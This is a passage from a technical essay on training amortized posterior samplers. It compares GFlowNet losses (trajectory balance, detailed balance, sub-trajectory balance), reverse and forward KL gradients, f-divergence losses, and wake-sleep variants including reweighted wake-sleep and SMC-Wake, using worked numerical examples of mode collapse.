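| Path to 00 through ?0 | 24.5 | 9.8 |
| Total reaching 00 | 49 | 49 |
| All flow through 0? | 25 | 40 |
| All flow through ?0 | 25 | 10 |

If P_B is learned, the network influences the target for each path. It can move flow between paths to the same hypothesis, but it cannot change their total flow, because the backward probabilities of those paths sum to one.

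Learning P_B can make training faster. Whitammer and colleagues tested this on a 64-by-64 grid, where the sampler starts in one corner and moves one square at a time until it chooses to stop. A fixed, uniform P_B allows only one correct forward policy, which the network may approach slowly. When P_B is learned too, many pairs of policies are correct, and the networks found one much sooner. On large grids, the learned forward policies tended to make all their moves in one direction before turning, perhaps because such a policy is simpler to represent.

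Tiapkin and colleagues suggest viewing a learned P_B as a game in which one player selects rewards and the other looks for a good forward policy under them. They leave the formal analysis to future work. The first player selects only the rewards for intermediate steps, and R(x) still determines the total for each hypothesis.

The choice among correct flows can still affect the result of a real run. Shen and colleagues argue that a network trained on a small fraction of hypotheses must generalize to the rest, and that it generalizes better with some flows than with others. A learned P_B can therefore affect how the sampler handles hypotheses it has never visited, even if every visited path has zero loss.

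### Targets made from the network's own estimates

Trajectory balance uses a complete path, so every comparison includes R. Other GFlowNet losses use smaller pieces of the path, which requires the network to estimate flows inside the path as well as the total Z.

- Flow matching, the original method, compares the estimated flow into a state with the estimated flow out of it.
- Detailed balance compares the two ends of a single step from s to s′, using F(s) · P_F(s′ given s) = F(s′) · P_B(s given s′).
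- Sub-trajectory balance applies the same equation to a stretch of any length. The flow at its first state times the forward probabilities along it must equal the flow at its last state times the backward probabilities.

At a finished hypothesis, R(x) replaces the estimated flow. Everywhere else, the program compares one of the network's estimates with another, so the targets are bootstrapped, meaning they are computed partly from the network's own current estimates.

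Applying detailed balance to the path from the worked example shows the effect. Suppose the network again starts with an even forward policy and an estimated total flow of 8, and estimates the flow through 0? as 2. For the first step, the flow calculated from ?? is 8 × 1/4 = 2, which matches the estimate for 0?, so the loss is zero. The correct flow is 25, but this comparison doesn't include R, so it can't reveal the error. The comparison for the second step does include R. It sets 2 × 1/2 = 1 against 24.5, and the resulting update raises the estimate for 0?. The first step has a nonzero loss only after that update.

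Information about R therefore has to travel backwards along the path, one estimate at a time. If a GFlowNet builds a 120-bit string one bit at a time, only the last of the 120 comparisons includes R. Bengio, Jain and colleagues gave the comparisons at finished molecules ten times the weight of the others, so that accurate values there could spread to earlier states.

Although the targets move, detailed balance has the same solution as trajectory balance. If the detailed balance loss is zero on every step, multiplying the equations along a path cancels the intermediate flows. For the path above, F(0?) appears once on each side, leaving Ẑ · P_F(path) = 24.5. This is the trajectory balance equation, so the rest of the earlier proof applies. Full support is again necessary, since the equation must hold for every step. If P_B is fixed, the correct intermediate flows are also unique.

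### How this compares with temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state. It moves the estimate for a state towards the reward just received plus the current estimate for the next state. Bengio, Jain and colleagues based flow matching on this idea and warned that bootstrapping, the use of one estimate to update another, might cause optimisation difficulties similar to those in temporal-difference learning.

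Tiapkin and colleagues consider a reinforcement-learning agent that receives a reward of log P_B for each step and log R(x) at the end, plus a bonus for making its choices more random. They prove that, when P_B is fixed, the agent's best policy is the correct forward policy of the GFlowNet, and its best expected total from a state s, including the bonus, is log F(s). In the example, the two routes onward from 0? have rewards of log 24.5 and log 0.5, so the best total is log(24.5 + 0.5) = log 25. With some technical differences, detailed balance is a version of soft Q-learning, a known algorithm for this problem. Deleu also draws a parallel between trajectory balance and path consistency learning, another reinforcement-learning method.

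Basic temporal-difference learning estimates the value of an agent's current policy. The correct value of a state depends on what the agent does next, so it changes as the policy improves. In a GFlowNet with a fixed P_B, by contrast, the correct flow through 0? is 25 regardless of what the current sampler does, and only the network's estimate of it changes during training.

Reinforcement learning also offers a way to steady a bootstrapped target. Ordinary detailed balance adjusts the estimates on both sides of the comparison. Tiapkin and colleagues instead take one side from a target network, an old copy of the network that they replace from time to time. The target stays constant between replacements, but it still depends on the learner because it comes from a copy of the learner.

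### What bootstrapping costs

In the experiments by Whitammer and colleagues, trajectory balance often did better than the bootstrapped losses. One task was to generate peptides (short protein chains) that a classifier would judge likely to kill microbes. The best 100 peptides from trajectory balance had a mean score of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the bootstrapped alternative, and were more varied. On 120-bit strings, flow matching improved when each step added more bits, which shortened the paths. This fits the explanation that information about R travels slowly. On the small grids, all the GFlowNet losses eventually reached the same error.

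Bootstrapping is sometimes faster. Tiapkin and colleagues found that a variant of soft Q-learning with a target network converged faster on similar grids than trajectory balance and detailed balance. It also found more distinct high-scoring molecules than any GFlowNet loss they tried, including sub-trajectory balance.

Trajectory balance has its own weakness, noise, which *Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023) describes by looking at one part of a path. Suppose the sampler is at 0? and still chooses evenly between 00 and 01. If it goes to 00, trajectory balance implies a flow into 0? of 24.5 divided by 1/2, or 49. If it goes to 01, the implied flow is 0.5 divided by 1/2, or 1. The correct value is 25. As the probabilities of the last step approach 0.98 and 0.02, both implied flows approach 25 and the noise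 disappears.

So even in trajectory balance, the implied target for an early step depends on the network's probabilities for later steps. The target is independent of those probabilities only if we treat the complete path as the point being trained. Detailed balance replaces the noisy values of 49 and 1 with a single learned estimate, which is steadier but may be wrong.

Madan and colleagues use sub-trajectory balance to compromise between the two. They train on all stretches of a path and weight a stretch of length k in proportion to λᵏ. A λ close to zero gives detailed balance, and a very large λ gives trajectory balance. In their experiments, intermediate values sped up convergence and also worked on problems with long paths and rare rewards where earlier losses performed poorly.

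### When the answer to the first question is no

The target value is fully independent of the sampler when R comes from a fixed prior, likelihood and dataset, P_B is fixed, and training compares complete paths, with Z either known or cancelled by comparing the paths in pairs. Most GFlowNets in use relax at least one of these conditions.

| Variant | Part of the target that depends on the network | Part that stays fixed |
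|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance with a learned Ẑ | One factor shared by all paths | Ratios between the targets of different paths |
| Learned P_B | How R(x) is divided among the paths to x | The total for each hypothesis |
| Flow matching, detailed balance or sub-trajectory balance | Estimated flows through unfinished hypotheses | R at finished hypotheses |
| R from a model updated on the sampler's output | R itself | Only what the updates leave alone |

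In the first three variants, the sampler can affect how quickly training reaches the posterior. But if training has full support, the posterior is still the only distribution over hypotheses that gives zero loss. In the last variant, the sampler can change which distribution gives zero loss.

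## Does training on its own samples reward a sampler for where it looks?

Even when every target value is fixed, so that the sampler can't change which distribution is correct, training may still reward or penalise it for the points it visits. Two standard ways of deriving an on-policy update seem to differ on this, although on average they move the network in the same direction. Variational inference treats each draw as a choice that earns a reward, while squared-error regression takes the draws as given and corrects the network's output at each one.

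### The variational bound

Rearranging the formula for the reverse KL gives a quantity that we can estimate without knowing Z:

log Z − KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) · [log R(x) − log q(x)]

Variational inference maximises the right-hand side. If R is the prior times the likelihood, Z is the probability of the data, also called the evidence. A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side never exceeds log Z and is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

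The ELBO is the average of log R over the sampler's draws plus the entropy of q. The entropy is the average of −log q(x) over the same draws, and it is larger when q spreads its probability more evenly. In the four-hypothesis example, log Z is 4.605.

| Sampler | Average log R | Entropy | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 1.946 | 1.386 | 3.332 |
| Always draws 00 | 3.892 | 0 | 3.892 |
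| 0.97 on 00, 0.01 on each of the others | 3.814 | 0.168 | 3.982 |
| The posterior | 3.814 | 0.791 | 4.605 |

If we treat log R as a reward, the ELBO is the average reward plus an entropy bonus for variety. The sampler that always draws 00 has the highest average reward in the table. The lopsided sampler and the posterior have the same average reward, because both give the two modes a total probability of 0.98, so their ELBOs differ only in the entropy bonus. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such bonus. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a few outcomes because it maximises average reward, and that too little exploration is an incomplete explanation.

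### Two routes to the same step

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, E_q for an average over the sampler's draws, and

d(x) = log q(x) − log R(x) + log Z.

Since p(x) = R(x)/Z, d(x) is the logarithm of q(x)/p(x). It is positive where the sampler draws x too often and negative where it draws x too rarely. The reverse KL is E_q[d].

A change in the parameters affects this average in two ways. It changes d at each point, and it changes how often the sampler draws the point. We can work out the two effects separately:

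1. Because ∇q(x) = q(x) · ∇log q(x), the change in sampling contributes E_q[d · ∇log q].
2. R and Z don't depend on the network, so the change in d contributes E_q[∇log q]. This equals Σ ∇q(x), the gradient of the total probability. The total is always one, so the contribution is zero.
3. The gradient is therefore ∇KL(q||p) = E_q[d · ∇log q].

Statisticians call ∇log q the score function (unrelated to the score R), so this is a score-function gradient. Gradient descent raises the probability of points where d is negative and lowers it where d is positive. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses the same formula to adjust the probability of each choice in proportion to the reward that followed. Here the reward is −d(x), which is log R(x) − log q(x) minus a constant. In this derivation, the whole gradient comes from rewarding the sampler for where it looks.

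Regression minimizes the squared error, d². With a stop-gradient on the sampling, the program treats each draw as fixed, so the gradient at that draw is 2d · ∇log q. Averaged over draws from q, this gradient is 2E_q[d · ∇log q], exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL. *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* (2022) proved this equality for trajectory balance, where the samples are complete paths rather than hypotheses.

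Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found the same relationship in reinforcement learning and identified a common mistake. A programmer trying to reduce the KL may differentiate log [q(x)/p(x)] at the sampled points, forgetting that changing q also changes which points are sampled. The average update is then zero, as step 2 shows. In a test with 100 possible outcomes and four draws per update, this mistake caused the KL to rise, probably because the updates were pure noise. Differentiating half the squared log ratio gives the correct gradient on average, even though the average of half the squared log ratio is not the KL.

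The second of the three questions therefore has no single answer for this update, because one derivation credits the sampler for its visits and the other doesn't, even though their average steps are the same up to a factor of two. We need to know what the credit depends on, which here is −d. This is positive exactly where the sampler visits too rarely, so the credit pushes the sampler towards the posterior.

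### Matching and seeking

Researchers often call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" because a sampler trained on it tends to concentrate on some modes and neglect others. They contrast it with methods that "match" the whole distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) disputes this contrast for FlowRL, a matching method for language models, arguing that it still minimises a reverse KL.

The gradient equality supports this objection for on-policy training. If the network can represent the posterior, the squared error and the reverse KL both have it as their unique minimum, and training on either takes the same steps toward it on average. The sampler comes to neglect some modes during training, before it reaches that minimum.

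Consider two hypotheses, a and b, each with R = 50, so that Z is 100 and the correct probability of each is 0.5. The network has one adjustable number, the logit of q(a), which is log [q(a)/q(b)]. It should end at zero. The average gradient of the squared error, with the sampling held fixed, is

2 · q(a) · q(b) · logit.

This is about 0.40 when q(a) is 0.9, but only 0.09 when q(a) is 0.99. The step is in the right direction in both cases, but it gets smaller as the sampler gets worse, because the sampler draws b less often.

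Individual updates can also differ greatly from the average. If q(a) is 0.99, Z is known, and the step size is 1, each draw of a lowers the logit by 0.014 and each draw of b lowers it by 7.7. Draws of b make up 1% of the total but account for 85% of the average movement.

A policy gradient that leaves out Z has the same average, but its individual updates differ. If we double it for comparison, each draw of a raises the logit by 0.078 and each draw of b lowers it by 16.9. The updates move the sampler away from the posterior until it draws b. Even if q(a) stayed at 0.99, there would be a 37% chance of drawing no b in a hundred draws.

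Practitioners usually reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the average of log q(x) − log R(x) over the current batch. If every draw in the batch is a, every value equals the average and the network doesn't change. The same can happen with the learned log Ẑ in trajectory balance, which is in effect a running average. If it settles at a value that fits a alone, draws of a produce no update. With the true Z, draws of a do produce a correction, because Z already includes R(b).

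The two methods differ more when the training points come from somewhere other than the current sampler. A policy gradient must then weight each point by q(x) divided by the other source's probability of producing it. These weights can vary enormously, which makes the updates noisy. The squared error needs no weights, and its minimum stays the same as long as the source has full support. In the experiments of Whitammer and colleagues, trajectory balance had its clearest advantage in this setting. "Matching" is a reasonable description of a loss that can learn from any such source, but on-policy training with that loss can still miss a mode.

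### When the update also changes the sampling

The squared error behaves differently if the program removes the stop-gradient and tries to reduce E_q[d²] in every available way, including by changing which points the sampler draws. The gradient then has an extra term:

2E_q[d · ∇log q] + E_q[d² · ∇log q]

The extra term gives each draw a reward of −d². This is never positive, and it is most negative where the error is largest, whether the sampler draws that point too often or too rarely. This incentive would teach the lopsided sampler to avoid 11.

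The table shows the effect on the two equally probable hypotheses, again with the correct Z. A positive gradient means training lowers q(a) towards 0.5.

| q(a) | Gradient with sampling held fixed | Extra term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3955 | −0.2020 | 0.1935 |
| 0.99 | 0.0910 | −0.1469 | −0.0559 |

When q(a) is 0.9, the extra term roughly halves the gradient, so training still approaches the posterior but more slowly. When q(a) is 0.99, the extra term reverses the gradient's sign. Training then raises q(a) further and pushes q(b) toward zero, even though R(b) is fixed, Z is correct, and a and b are equally probable under the posterior.

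The full gradient is q(a) · q(b) · logit · (2 + d(a) + d(b)). When q(a) is above 0.5, the gradient changes sign at a q(a) of about 0.965, where d(a) + d(b) = −2. The average squared error is zero at the posterior, rises to about 0.66 at this point, then falls towards 0.48 as q(a) approaches 1. A sampler that starts beyond the peak can therefore reduce its error by moving further from the posterior. The posterior is still the only distribution with zero average error, so proving that a loss has a unique minimum does not rule out this failure.

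Whitammer and colleagues write the same quantity as an average of log²(p/q) and point out that log² is not convex for large ratios. It becomes concave when p(x) is more than about 2.7 times q(x), which happens at points where the sampler assigns too little probability. In their setting, on-policy updates to a learned backward policy follow the gradient of this quantity, along with a term for the error in Ẑ. These updates don't reward avoidance, because the paths are sampled from the forward policy and the backward policy can't affect which ones appear.

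A small detail of the code can determine whether a program includes the extra term. If the program stores the draws and scores them afterwards, they are constants and the term is absent. But when hypotheses are continuous, programs often compute each draw as a smooth function of the network's parameters and random noise, and automatic differentiation then tracks how the parameters affect the draw. The ELBO needs this, because its gradient depends on how the sampling changes. Applying the same code to the squared error adds the extra term, which rewards the network for drawing hypotheses where its error is small, unless the programmer inserts a stop-gradient.

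### Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus

The reward interpretation of the ELBO also holds for samplers that build a hypothesis in steps. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that for their agent, which earns log P_B and log R plus an entropy bonus, the expected total under any forward policy, good or bad, is

log Z − KL(paths from the sampler || correct paths).

This is the ELBO with paths in place of hypotheses. Maximising the agent's expected total is therefore the same as minimising the reverse KL between path distributions, so on-policy trajectory balance is a policy gradient for this agent.

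The KL between paths is never smaller than the KL between hypotheses, so reducing it to zero guarantees correct samples. It can also penalise differences between paths that don't affect the distribution of samples. Suppose a sampler draws the four hypotheses with the right probabilities but settles the first answer before the second 80% of the time, while a fixed backward policy splits the flow evenly between the two orders. The KL between hypotheses is zero, but the KL between paths is 0.19.

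The entropy bonus must also have the right weight. Tiapkin and colleagues explain that a weight of 1 gives probabilities proportional to R. A weight of λ, with the intermediate rewards scaled to match, gives probabilities proportional to R raised to the power 1/λ. For two hypotheses with R of 49 and 30, a weight of 1 gives probabilities of 62% and 38%. A weight of 0.1 gives 99.3% and 0.7%, so even a perfectly trained sampler will almost never draw the second hypothesis. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the biased results of earlier reinforcement-learning comparisons partly to weights below 1 and partly to intermediate rewards of zero.

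A similar problem occurs when training penalises distance from a reference model instead of rewarding entropy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that mode coverage then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on the scale of the rewards relative to the reference probabilities. With common settings, the target distribution itself has only one mode. It is therefore important to check which distribution an objective specifies before blaming the reverse KL for a missing mode. In posterior sampling, the prior and likelihood determine that distribution, provided the entropy weight is 1.

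Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) prove in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* that, with a fixed backward policy, the trajectory balance and path consistency learning losses are the same up to a constant factor, and that this also holds for sub-trajectory balance. The result holds for every path, regardless of where the paths come from, whereas the equality between regression and the policy gradient holds only for average on-policy steps.

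Trajectory balance and path consistency learning performed similarly on all three tasks tested, which included inferring causal diagrams and building evolutionary trees. For each of six sets of biological sequences, the correlation between the sampler's log probabilities and the correct ones differed by at most 0.04 between the two methods.

These results further weaken the claim that the proposed Scientist AI differs from reinforcement learning by having no explicit reward signal. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm with log R as its reward can produce a posterior sampler. The important difference is that, for a posterior over a fixed dataset, this reward depends only on the hypothesis, not on anything that happens after deployment.

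### Other divergences

The squared error is one of many losses with this property. An f-divergence is the average of f(q(x)/p(x)) over the posterior p, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the forward KL.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Squared Error*, proved that different regression losses for GFlowNets correspond to different f-divergences. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, develop the same idea for generative models more broadly. The argument extends the earlier calculation:

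1. The gradient of an f-divergence is E_q[f′(q/p) · ∇log q], where f′ is the derivative of f.
2. A regression loss ℓ(d), with the sampling held fixed, has the average gradient E_q[ℓ′(d) · ∇log q].
3. Since q/p = eᵈ, the two agree if ℓ′(d) = f′(eᵈ) − f′(1). The constant f′(1) doesn't affect the average, because E_q[∇log q] is zero, and it makes the loss smallest at d = 0.

Conversely, any strictly convex, differentiable loss on d with its minimum at zero has a matching f-divergence. As with the squared error, the gradients match only on-policy, but the posterior still minimizes the loss under any training distribution that covers it.

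The table shows four of these losses for hypotheses a and b, again with the sampling held fixed. The squared error here includes a factor of one half so that all four losses have the same curvature at zero.

| Divergence | Loss | Average gradient at q(a) = 0.9 | Average gradient at q(a) = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ² | eᵈ − d − 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Reverse KL | d²/2 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Hellinger | 4e^(−d/2) + 2d − 4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
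| Forward KL | e^(−d) + d − 1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Only the forward KL has a gradient toward b that grows as the sampler draws b less often. The sampler's own draws can be used to estimate this gradient, even though the forward KL is an average over posterior samples, which aren't available. The loss compensates for the rarity of b with a larger update each time b is drawn. When q(a) is 0.99, one draw of b moves the logit by about 49, compared with 3.9 for the reverse KL. If the sampler doesn't draw b, neither loss uses R(b).

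Programmers have also used the forward KL loss by mistake. Its formula is a popular low-noise estimate of the reverse KL, and Tang and Munos found several projects that differentiated it, thinking this would reduce the reverse KL. They were following the gradient of the forward KL instead.

The choice of loss changed what samplers found when Fawkes and Hartford tested the four losses on a grid with a mode near each corner. Samplers trained with the forward KL and Hellinger losses found all four modes faster than with standard trajectory balance. The sampler trained with the Pearson loss stayed stuck at the first mode it found.

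Hu and colleagues trained samplers to generate 120-bit strings from a distribution with 60 modes. With trajectory balance, samplers trained on the squared error found every mode in one run out of five, while those trained on the forward KL or Hellinger loss did so in all five. However, among the runs that did not collapse, the squared error gave a higher rank correlation between the sampler's probabilities and the correct ones, at 0.81 compared with about 0.74 for the other two losses.

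The large updates may also limit this approach. Fawkes and Hartford use a parameter α that gives the forward KL at 0 and the reverse KL at 1. Their samplers for designing molecules needed values much closer to 1 to train stably. A value of 0.75 produced more varied molecules than standard trajectory balance, while 1.2 led to mode collapse. They got the most diverse high-scoring molecules by starting at 0.75 and gradually raising α to 1.2.

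## What does wake-sleep learn from samples the model dreams up?

The forward KL pushes a sampler most strongly towards the regions it neglects, but an estimate made from the sampler's own draws omits any region the sampler has not yet drawn from. The wake-sleep algorithm keeps the forward KL but takes its training points from a second model. Hinton, Dayan and colleagues introduced it in *The wake-sleep algorithm for unsupervised neural networks* (1995) as a way for networks to learn the structure of images without labels.

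Wake-sleep trains two networks. A generative model draws hidden causes x and then produces data D from them. A recognition network, q(x | D), takes data and proposes causes, so it is an amortized sampler for the generative model's posterior.

### The two phases

In the wake phase, the program samples causes x for a real dataset D from the recognition network q, then updates the generative model p to raise log p(x, D). With q fixed, this maximises the ELBO over generative models.

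In the sleep phase, the generative model draws causes x, then draws data D from those causes. Hinton and colleagues call the result a fantasy, and later papers often call it a dream. An update to the recognition network then raises log q(x | D), the log probability the network assigns to the causes that produced D.

The two phases minimise different quantities. Maximising the ELBO over q as well would minimise the reverse KL, but the sleep phase minimises the forward KL. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch and treated it as an approximation error, and Deleu notes that wake-sleep is not guaranteed to converge to a maximum of the likelihood. Still, in a small test on 4-by-4 images of horizontal or vertical bars, the model generated images with almost exactly the right probabilities after two million examples.

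In posterior sampling, the prior and likelihood are often given. We can then freeze the generative model, which fixes the posterior, and use only the sleep phase.

### Why dreams are exact posterior samples

A dreamed pair has probability p(x) · p(D | x), which by Bayes' rule equals p(D) · p(x | D). Drawing the causes x first and then the dataset D therefore gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing D first and then x from its exact posterior. The program only has to run the model forwards, without computing that posterior, Z, or even R.

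The average of −log q(x | D) over dreamed pairs equals the forward KL averaged over dreamed datasets, plus a term that does not depend on q. The gradient of this average is the average of −∇log q(x | D), which the program can estimate without bias from any number of dreams.

In the four-hypothesis example, the generative model produces the observed dataset with probability 0.1, so about 1,000 of 10,000 dreams will match it. On average, 490 of these come from hypothesis 00, 490 from 11, and 10 from each of the other two, in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

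Suppose the recognition network gives this dataset a probability of 0.979 on 00, 0.001 on 11 and 0.01 on each of the others. Training still includes the 490 dreams that came from 11, because the network has no part in choosing them. The answer to all three questions about independence is therefore no. The training pairs do not depend on q, the update gives no credit for visits, and the network's outputs do not affect which points training uses.

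Habermann and colleagues used this procedure for their skin-lesion model, under its modern name, neural posterior estimation. In *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025) proved a guarantee for it that ELBO training generally lacks. If q belongs to an exponential family, a class that includes Gaussians, the sleep objective is strictly convex in the network's outputs, so it has at most one minimum. For a two-layer network, gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to that minimum as the network's width goes to infinity. In their experiments, ordinary finite-width networks behaved much as the theory predicts, while ELBO training often stopped at poor local optima.

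### Practising on the wrong data

The drawback is that wake-sleep trains the recognition network on dreamed datasets, but the network will be used on real ones. In the four-hypothesis example, one dream in ten matches the real dataset. In a problem with thousands of measurements, no dream will match exactly, so the network has to generalise from dreams that are only similar. If the model describes reality poorly, there may be no similar dreams either.

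*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) tests a network trained only on simulated pairs. The paper's simplest problem has ten unknown means, each with a standard normal prior and one noisy measurement. The network fails completely once the measurements lie about two prior standard deviations from the prior mean. Its approximate posterior is then wrong and has almost no spread.

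Their remedy adds a loss on real data, for which nobody knows the true causes. If q is the correct posterior, R(x) / q(x | D) equals Z at every x, so they penalise the variance of its logarithm across several draws of x. When the likelihood is known, the exact posterior minimises this loss whatever real datasets are used, and adding as few as four greatly improved the results. But the draws of x come from the current sampler, so the loss can miss a mode that the sampler rarely visits. Ten draws from the lopsided network above will all be 00 about 81% of the time, which makes the variance zero. The sampler then has to learn the missing mode from the simulated pairs, which remain part of the training.

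Dreams have an advantage when real data are scarce. In *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022) studied variational autoencoders, which train a generative model and a recognition network together on the ELBO, and found that most of the overfitting came from the recognition network. They then used a trained model to generate the "real" images, so that its dreams were perfectly realistic. A recognition network trained on an unlimited supply of dreams did better on new images than one trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 10,000. With imperfect models, dreams could make the network worse, so they settled on an equal mixture of real and dreamed images.

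The reverse KL allows training on real datasets only, which would be simpler, but the forward KL needs posterior samples, which are available without extra work only for dreamed data. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, compared the two across many statistical models and found the reverse KL generally better for prediction. The gap was sometimes large. On a one-dimensional nonlinear regression, the best-performing kind of network they tried had a squared prediction error of 0.39 when trained on the reverse KL and about 16 when trained on the forward KL. However, a model can predict well without covering every mode of the posterior, so this comparison provides little evidence about coverage.

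### Reweighted wake-sleep

Bornschein and Bengio (2014), in *Reweighted Wake-Sleep*, found a way to aim for the forward KL on real data. It replaces the missing posterior samples with weighted proposals from the recognition network:

1. For a real dataset D, the network proposes K causes, x₁ to x_K.
2. The program computes a weight for each, w_k = R(x_k) / q(x_k | D). The weight is large where the network proposes a cause too rarely.
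3. It divides each weight by the sum of all K, so that they add up to one. The unknown Z cancels.
4. The update follows the weighted average of ∇log q(x_k | D).

Statisticians call this self-normalized importance sampling. As K grows, the weighted proposals approach the posterior if q covers it. For finite K the estimate is biased, because the program divides by a sum that is only an estimate from the same proposals.

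The bias is easiest to see with K = 1. The single weight is then always one, whatever R is, so the update raises the probability of whichever cause the network proposed. These updates cancel on average, but each one makes the same proposal more likely next time.

The lopsided network proposes 11 with probability 0.001 at each draw, so with K = 10, about 99% of batches (0.999¹⁰) don't contain it, although it has almost half of the posterior probability. In the remaining 1%, a single 11 gets about 99% of the weight. The table shows the average over all batches.

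| Combination | Network's probability | Correct posterior | Average weighted estimate, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.979 | 0.49 | 0.955 |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.010 |
| 01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.018 |

The network is in effect training towards the last column. The estimate for 11 is roughly K times the network's own probability for it, so a different sampler would produce a different target, and the answer to the first question here is yes. This dependence fades slowly as K increases. With 1,000 proposals, 37% of batches still lack 11, and the average estimate is 0.36.

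The average update still moves towards the posterior, but only weakly. If each combination has its own logit, the exact forward KL would push the logit of 11 up with a gradient of 0.489, whereas the weighted estimate gives 0.009. The reverse KL gives 0.007, so the weighted estimate loses most of the forward KL's advantage.

Bornschein and Bengio still got good results despite this in their experiments, which used images of handwritten digits and K = 5. They scored each generative model by the average log-likelihood of test images, where higher is better. Training the recognition network only on dreams gave −93.4, training it only on weighted proposals gave −92.8, and using both gave −91.9. Leaving it untrained gave −171.4. Using more than 5 to 25 proposals improved the results little. However, these scores measure the generative model, and a recognition network can miss part of the posterior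 without lowering them much.

### Which bias does more harm?

*Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (Le, Kosiorek and colleagues, 2018) compares the two updates. Both are biased if the aim is accurate inference on real data. The sleep update averages over datasets generated by the model instead of real ones, and the wake update averages over causes that don't follow the model's exact posterior.

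In one experiment, the data were sentences from a small textbook grammar and the causes were parse trees. The sleep update clearly outperformed the update based on weighted proposals. A proposed tree almost never generated the observed sentence, so the weighted proposals were nearly useless, whereas every dreamed sentence came with its correct tree.

Another experiment used numbers drawn from 20 overlapping clusters. The generative model had to learn how common each cluster was, and the recognition network had to infer which cluster each number came from. When the model started with badly wrong frequencies, its dreams looked little like the real data, so the sleep update did worst. The wake update with many proposals did best. When the model started with equal frequencies, which were closer to the truth, the sleep update did better. Le and colleagues conclude that the better update depends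 on which bias dominates in a given problem.

With only two proposals, the wake update failed too, and the network stopped proposing some clusters. Le and colleagues fixed this by drawing each proposal from the network with probability 0.8 and uniformly at random otherwise. In the four-hypothesis example, the same mixture would raise the chance of proposing 11 from 0.001 to about 0.05 and cut the share of ten-draw batches that miss 11 from 99% to 59%. Uniform draws help here because both problems have few options, four hypotheses in one and 20 clusters in the other.

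### Keeping the sampler out of its own training signal

McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, attribute the failures to a "circular pathology", in which q is trained on its own proposals. The wake update appears to follow the gradient of a loss, the weighted average of −log q over those proposals. McNamara et al. prove that for any K, some wrong distribution has a lower loss than the posterior. In the four-hypothesis example, a network that always proposes 00 has a loss of zero, while the exact posterior has a loss of 0.79.

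That proof suggests an explanation for the collapse but is not conclusive, because the actual update applies a stop-gradient to the proposals and weights, so training does not minimise this loss. The paper presents the explanation as a conjecture. Its experiments are stronger evidence that collapse happens, even with 1,000 proposals.

Their method, SMC-Wake, gets its weighted causes from sequential Monte Carlo, which moves a population of hypotheses gradually from the prior to the posterior:

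1. Draw K hypotheses from the prior.
2. Multiply the prior by the likelihood raised to a small power, and weight each hypothesis by how much its score has changed.
3. Resample in proportion to the weights, which copies good hypotheses and drops poor ones.
4. Move each copy with a few Metropolis–Hastings steps, so that the copies spread out.
5. Raise the power and repeat until it reaches one.

In the four-hypothesis example, the probability of 11 would rise from 0.25 under the prior to 0.44 with a power of one half, and then to 0.49. Only 6% of ten-draw batches from the prior lack 11. The recognition network cannot change that figure because the procedure doesn't use the network.

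A single run is still slightly biased, since it divides by its own estimate of Z. McNamara and colleagues therefore average the estimates of Z over all the runs so far. With K fixed, the bias then disappears as the number of runs increases. A hundred runs of 100 hypotheses also gave better training than a single run of 10,000 with similar computation, because the big run tended to end up with many copies of a few hypotheses.

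They tested SMC-Wake on several problems:

- **Two moons.** The posterior for each of 100 data points consists of two separate crescents. The wake update collapsed almost to a single point within 1,000 steps. Drawing half of the proposals from the prior helped, but the result was still far from the correct shape, which only SMC-Wake captured.
- **Handwritten digits.** With 1,000 images, the wake update led to nearly identical reconstructions of every zero. SMC-Wake reproduced the individual images closely.
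- **A 50-dimensional Gaussian.** A variant of SMC-Wake reached a forward KL of 1,387 in 40,000 steps. A rival that takes its proposals from the recognition network was at 2,339 after 500,000. The network could have represented the posterior almost exactly, so even the better figure is a large error.
- **Galaxy spectra.** SMC-Wake inferred 11 physical properties from simulated spectra and broadly matched a long Markov chain run, though its posteriors were somewhat too wide.

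Each run takes far more computation than a batch of ordinary proposals, and training needs runs for every real dataset. This brings back some of the work that amortization was meant to save, but only during training.

The circular update is still in use. *Scalable Discrete Diffusion Samplers* (2025) trains on the same self-normalized weights and draws its proposals from the sampler being trained. *Neural Importance Resampling* (2025), which trains a network to propose configurations of a quantum system, reports that the forward KL was more robust than the reverse KL despite the bias. The reverse KL often left probable configurations with almost no chance of being proposed, and reweighting could not recover them. *Efficient Inference for Coupled Hidden Markov Models in Continuous Time* (2025) instead trains the approximate posterior on dreams and uses sequential Monte Carlo on real data to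 update the generative model.

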